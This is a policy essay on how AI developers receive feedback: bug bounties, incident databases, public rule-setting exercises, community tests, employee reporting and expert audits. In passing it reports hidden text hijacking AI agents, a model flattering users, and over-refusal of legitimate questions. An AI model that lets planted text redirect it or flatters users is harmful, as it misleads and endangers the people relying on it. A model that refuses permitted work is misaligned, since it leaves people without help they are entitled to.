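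Developers decide which findings to reward, and they have less reason to reward those that would merely embarrass them. In March 2026 OpenAI began paying for reports of safety problems, such as hidden text that hijacks an AI agent at least half the time. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), except in occasional private campaigns on subjects such as biological risk. The launch announcement predates any results.

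Incident databases collect cases where AI has already caused harm. The AI Incident Database accepts reports from anyone about any system and publishes them. This is one of the few ways people who don't use a model can give feedback on it. But a long list of incidents may only mean that a developer has many users or attracts journalists, so a report card would need to divide the count by usage, which developers rarely publish. It is also hard to find a case where a developer changed its conduct because of a database entry rather than the news story or lawsuit behind it.

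### Public input and community tests

Some developers have asked the public what rules a model should follow. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the resulting rules and called the exercise Collective Constitutional AI. It later reported adding one principle from this work, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its Claude 3 models.

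OpenAI credits several improvements in the September 2025 version of its own rules to a similar process, which it calls Collective Alignment. Both companies have documented changes to what they ask their models to do, but neither change shows that the models behaved differently with users. Each company also chose which suggestions to accept.

Community groups can also write their own tests. Farmers might check whether a chatbot gives sound advice about local crops, or a disability group might check how it describes its members. Each group can choose what matters to it, as the Ugandan schools did when they designed their own cards, but here the results would still be comparable because a group can put the same questions to every developer's model. That makes these tests better suited to report cards than a general vote. The Collective Intelligence Project runs a website, Weval, for such tests,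 but no developer appears to have publicly credited one with a change to a model.

### Employees

Staff feedback has changed a developer's behaviour in at least one well-documented case. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise never to criticise the company. Within about a week, OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the promise. The decision made it easier to speak about safety, but it didn't change any safety practice.

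It also took a leak to the press. California's transparency law now protects certain staff who report catastrophic dangers and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. If such a channel works, the company fixes the problem and the public may never hear of it, so the effect of protected reporting is very hard to study. A developer could at least publish how many reports it received and how many led to a change.

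### Feedback and expert audit

Feedback is most valuable for finding harms that experts have not thought to test for. In April 2025 OpenAI was testing its most advanced models for help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, but not for flattery. Users noticed the flattery within days. A flaw that harms one user in 100,000 would harm about 7,000 of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users, and some would probably complain. A tester who tried 1,000 conversations would very likely miss it.

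Users and affected people can also check promises that graders have to take on trust. A company might get marks for a policy of removing fake sexual images, but the people in those images know whether it answered their removal requests. Unlike spontaneous protests, organised feedback could collect this evidence from the same kinds of people for every developer.

The case for expert audit is much stronger for rare and severe harms. If a model gives one person real help with a pathogen, that person has no reason to complain, and everyone else's conversations look normal. Feedback would therefore reveal the problem only after an attack. An expert can test the dangerous requests beforehand, with the safeguards on and off.

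Feedback could even weaken protection against such harms. A biology student whose question is wrongly refused notices and complains, but nobody reports an attack that a safeguard prevented. By January 2026, OpenAI's users had asked it to fix unnecessary refusals and overly cautious answers, among other problems. Many of those complaints were probably justified, but a developer that relied on them to decide how strict to be would hear almost entirely about excessive caution.

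Employees, unlike users and the public, can see when a biosecurity test is missing, so even an expert audit needs to give them a safe way to speak to the auditor.
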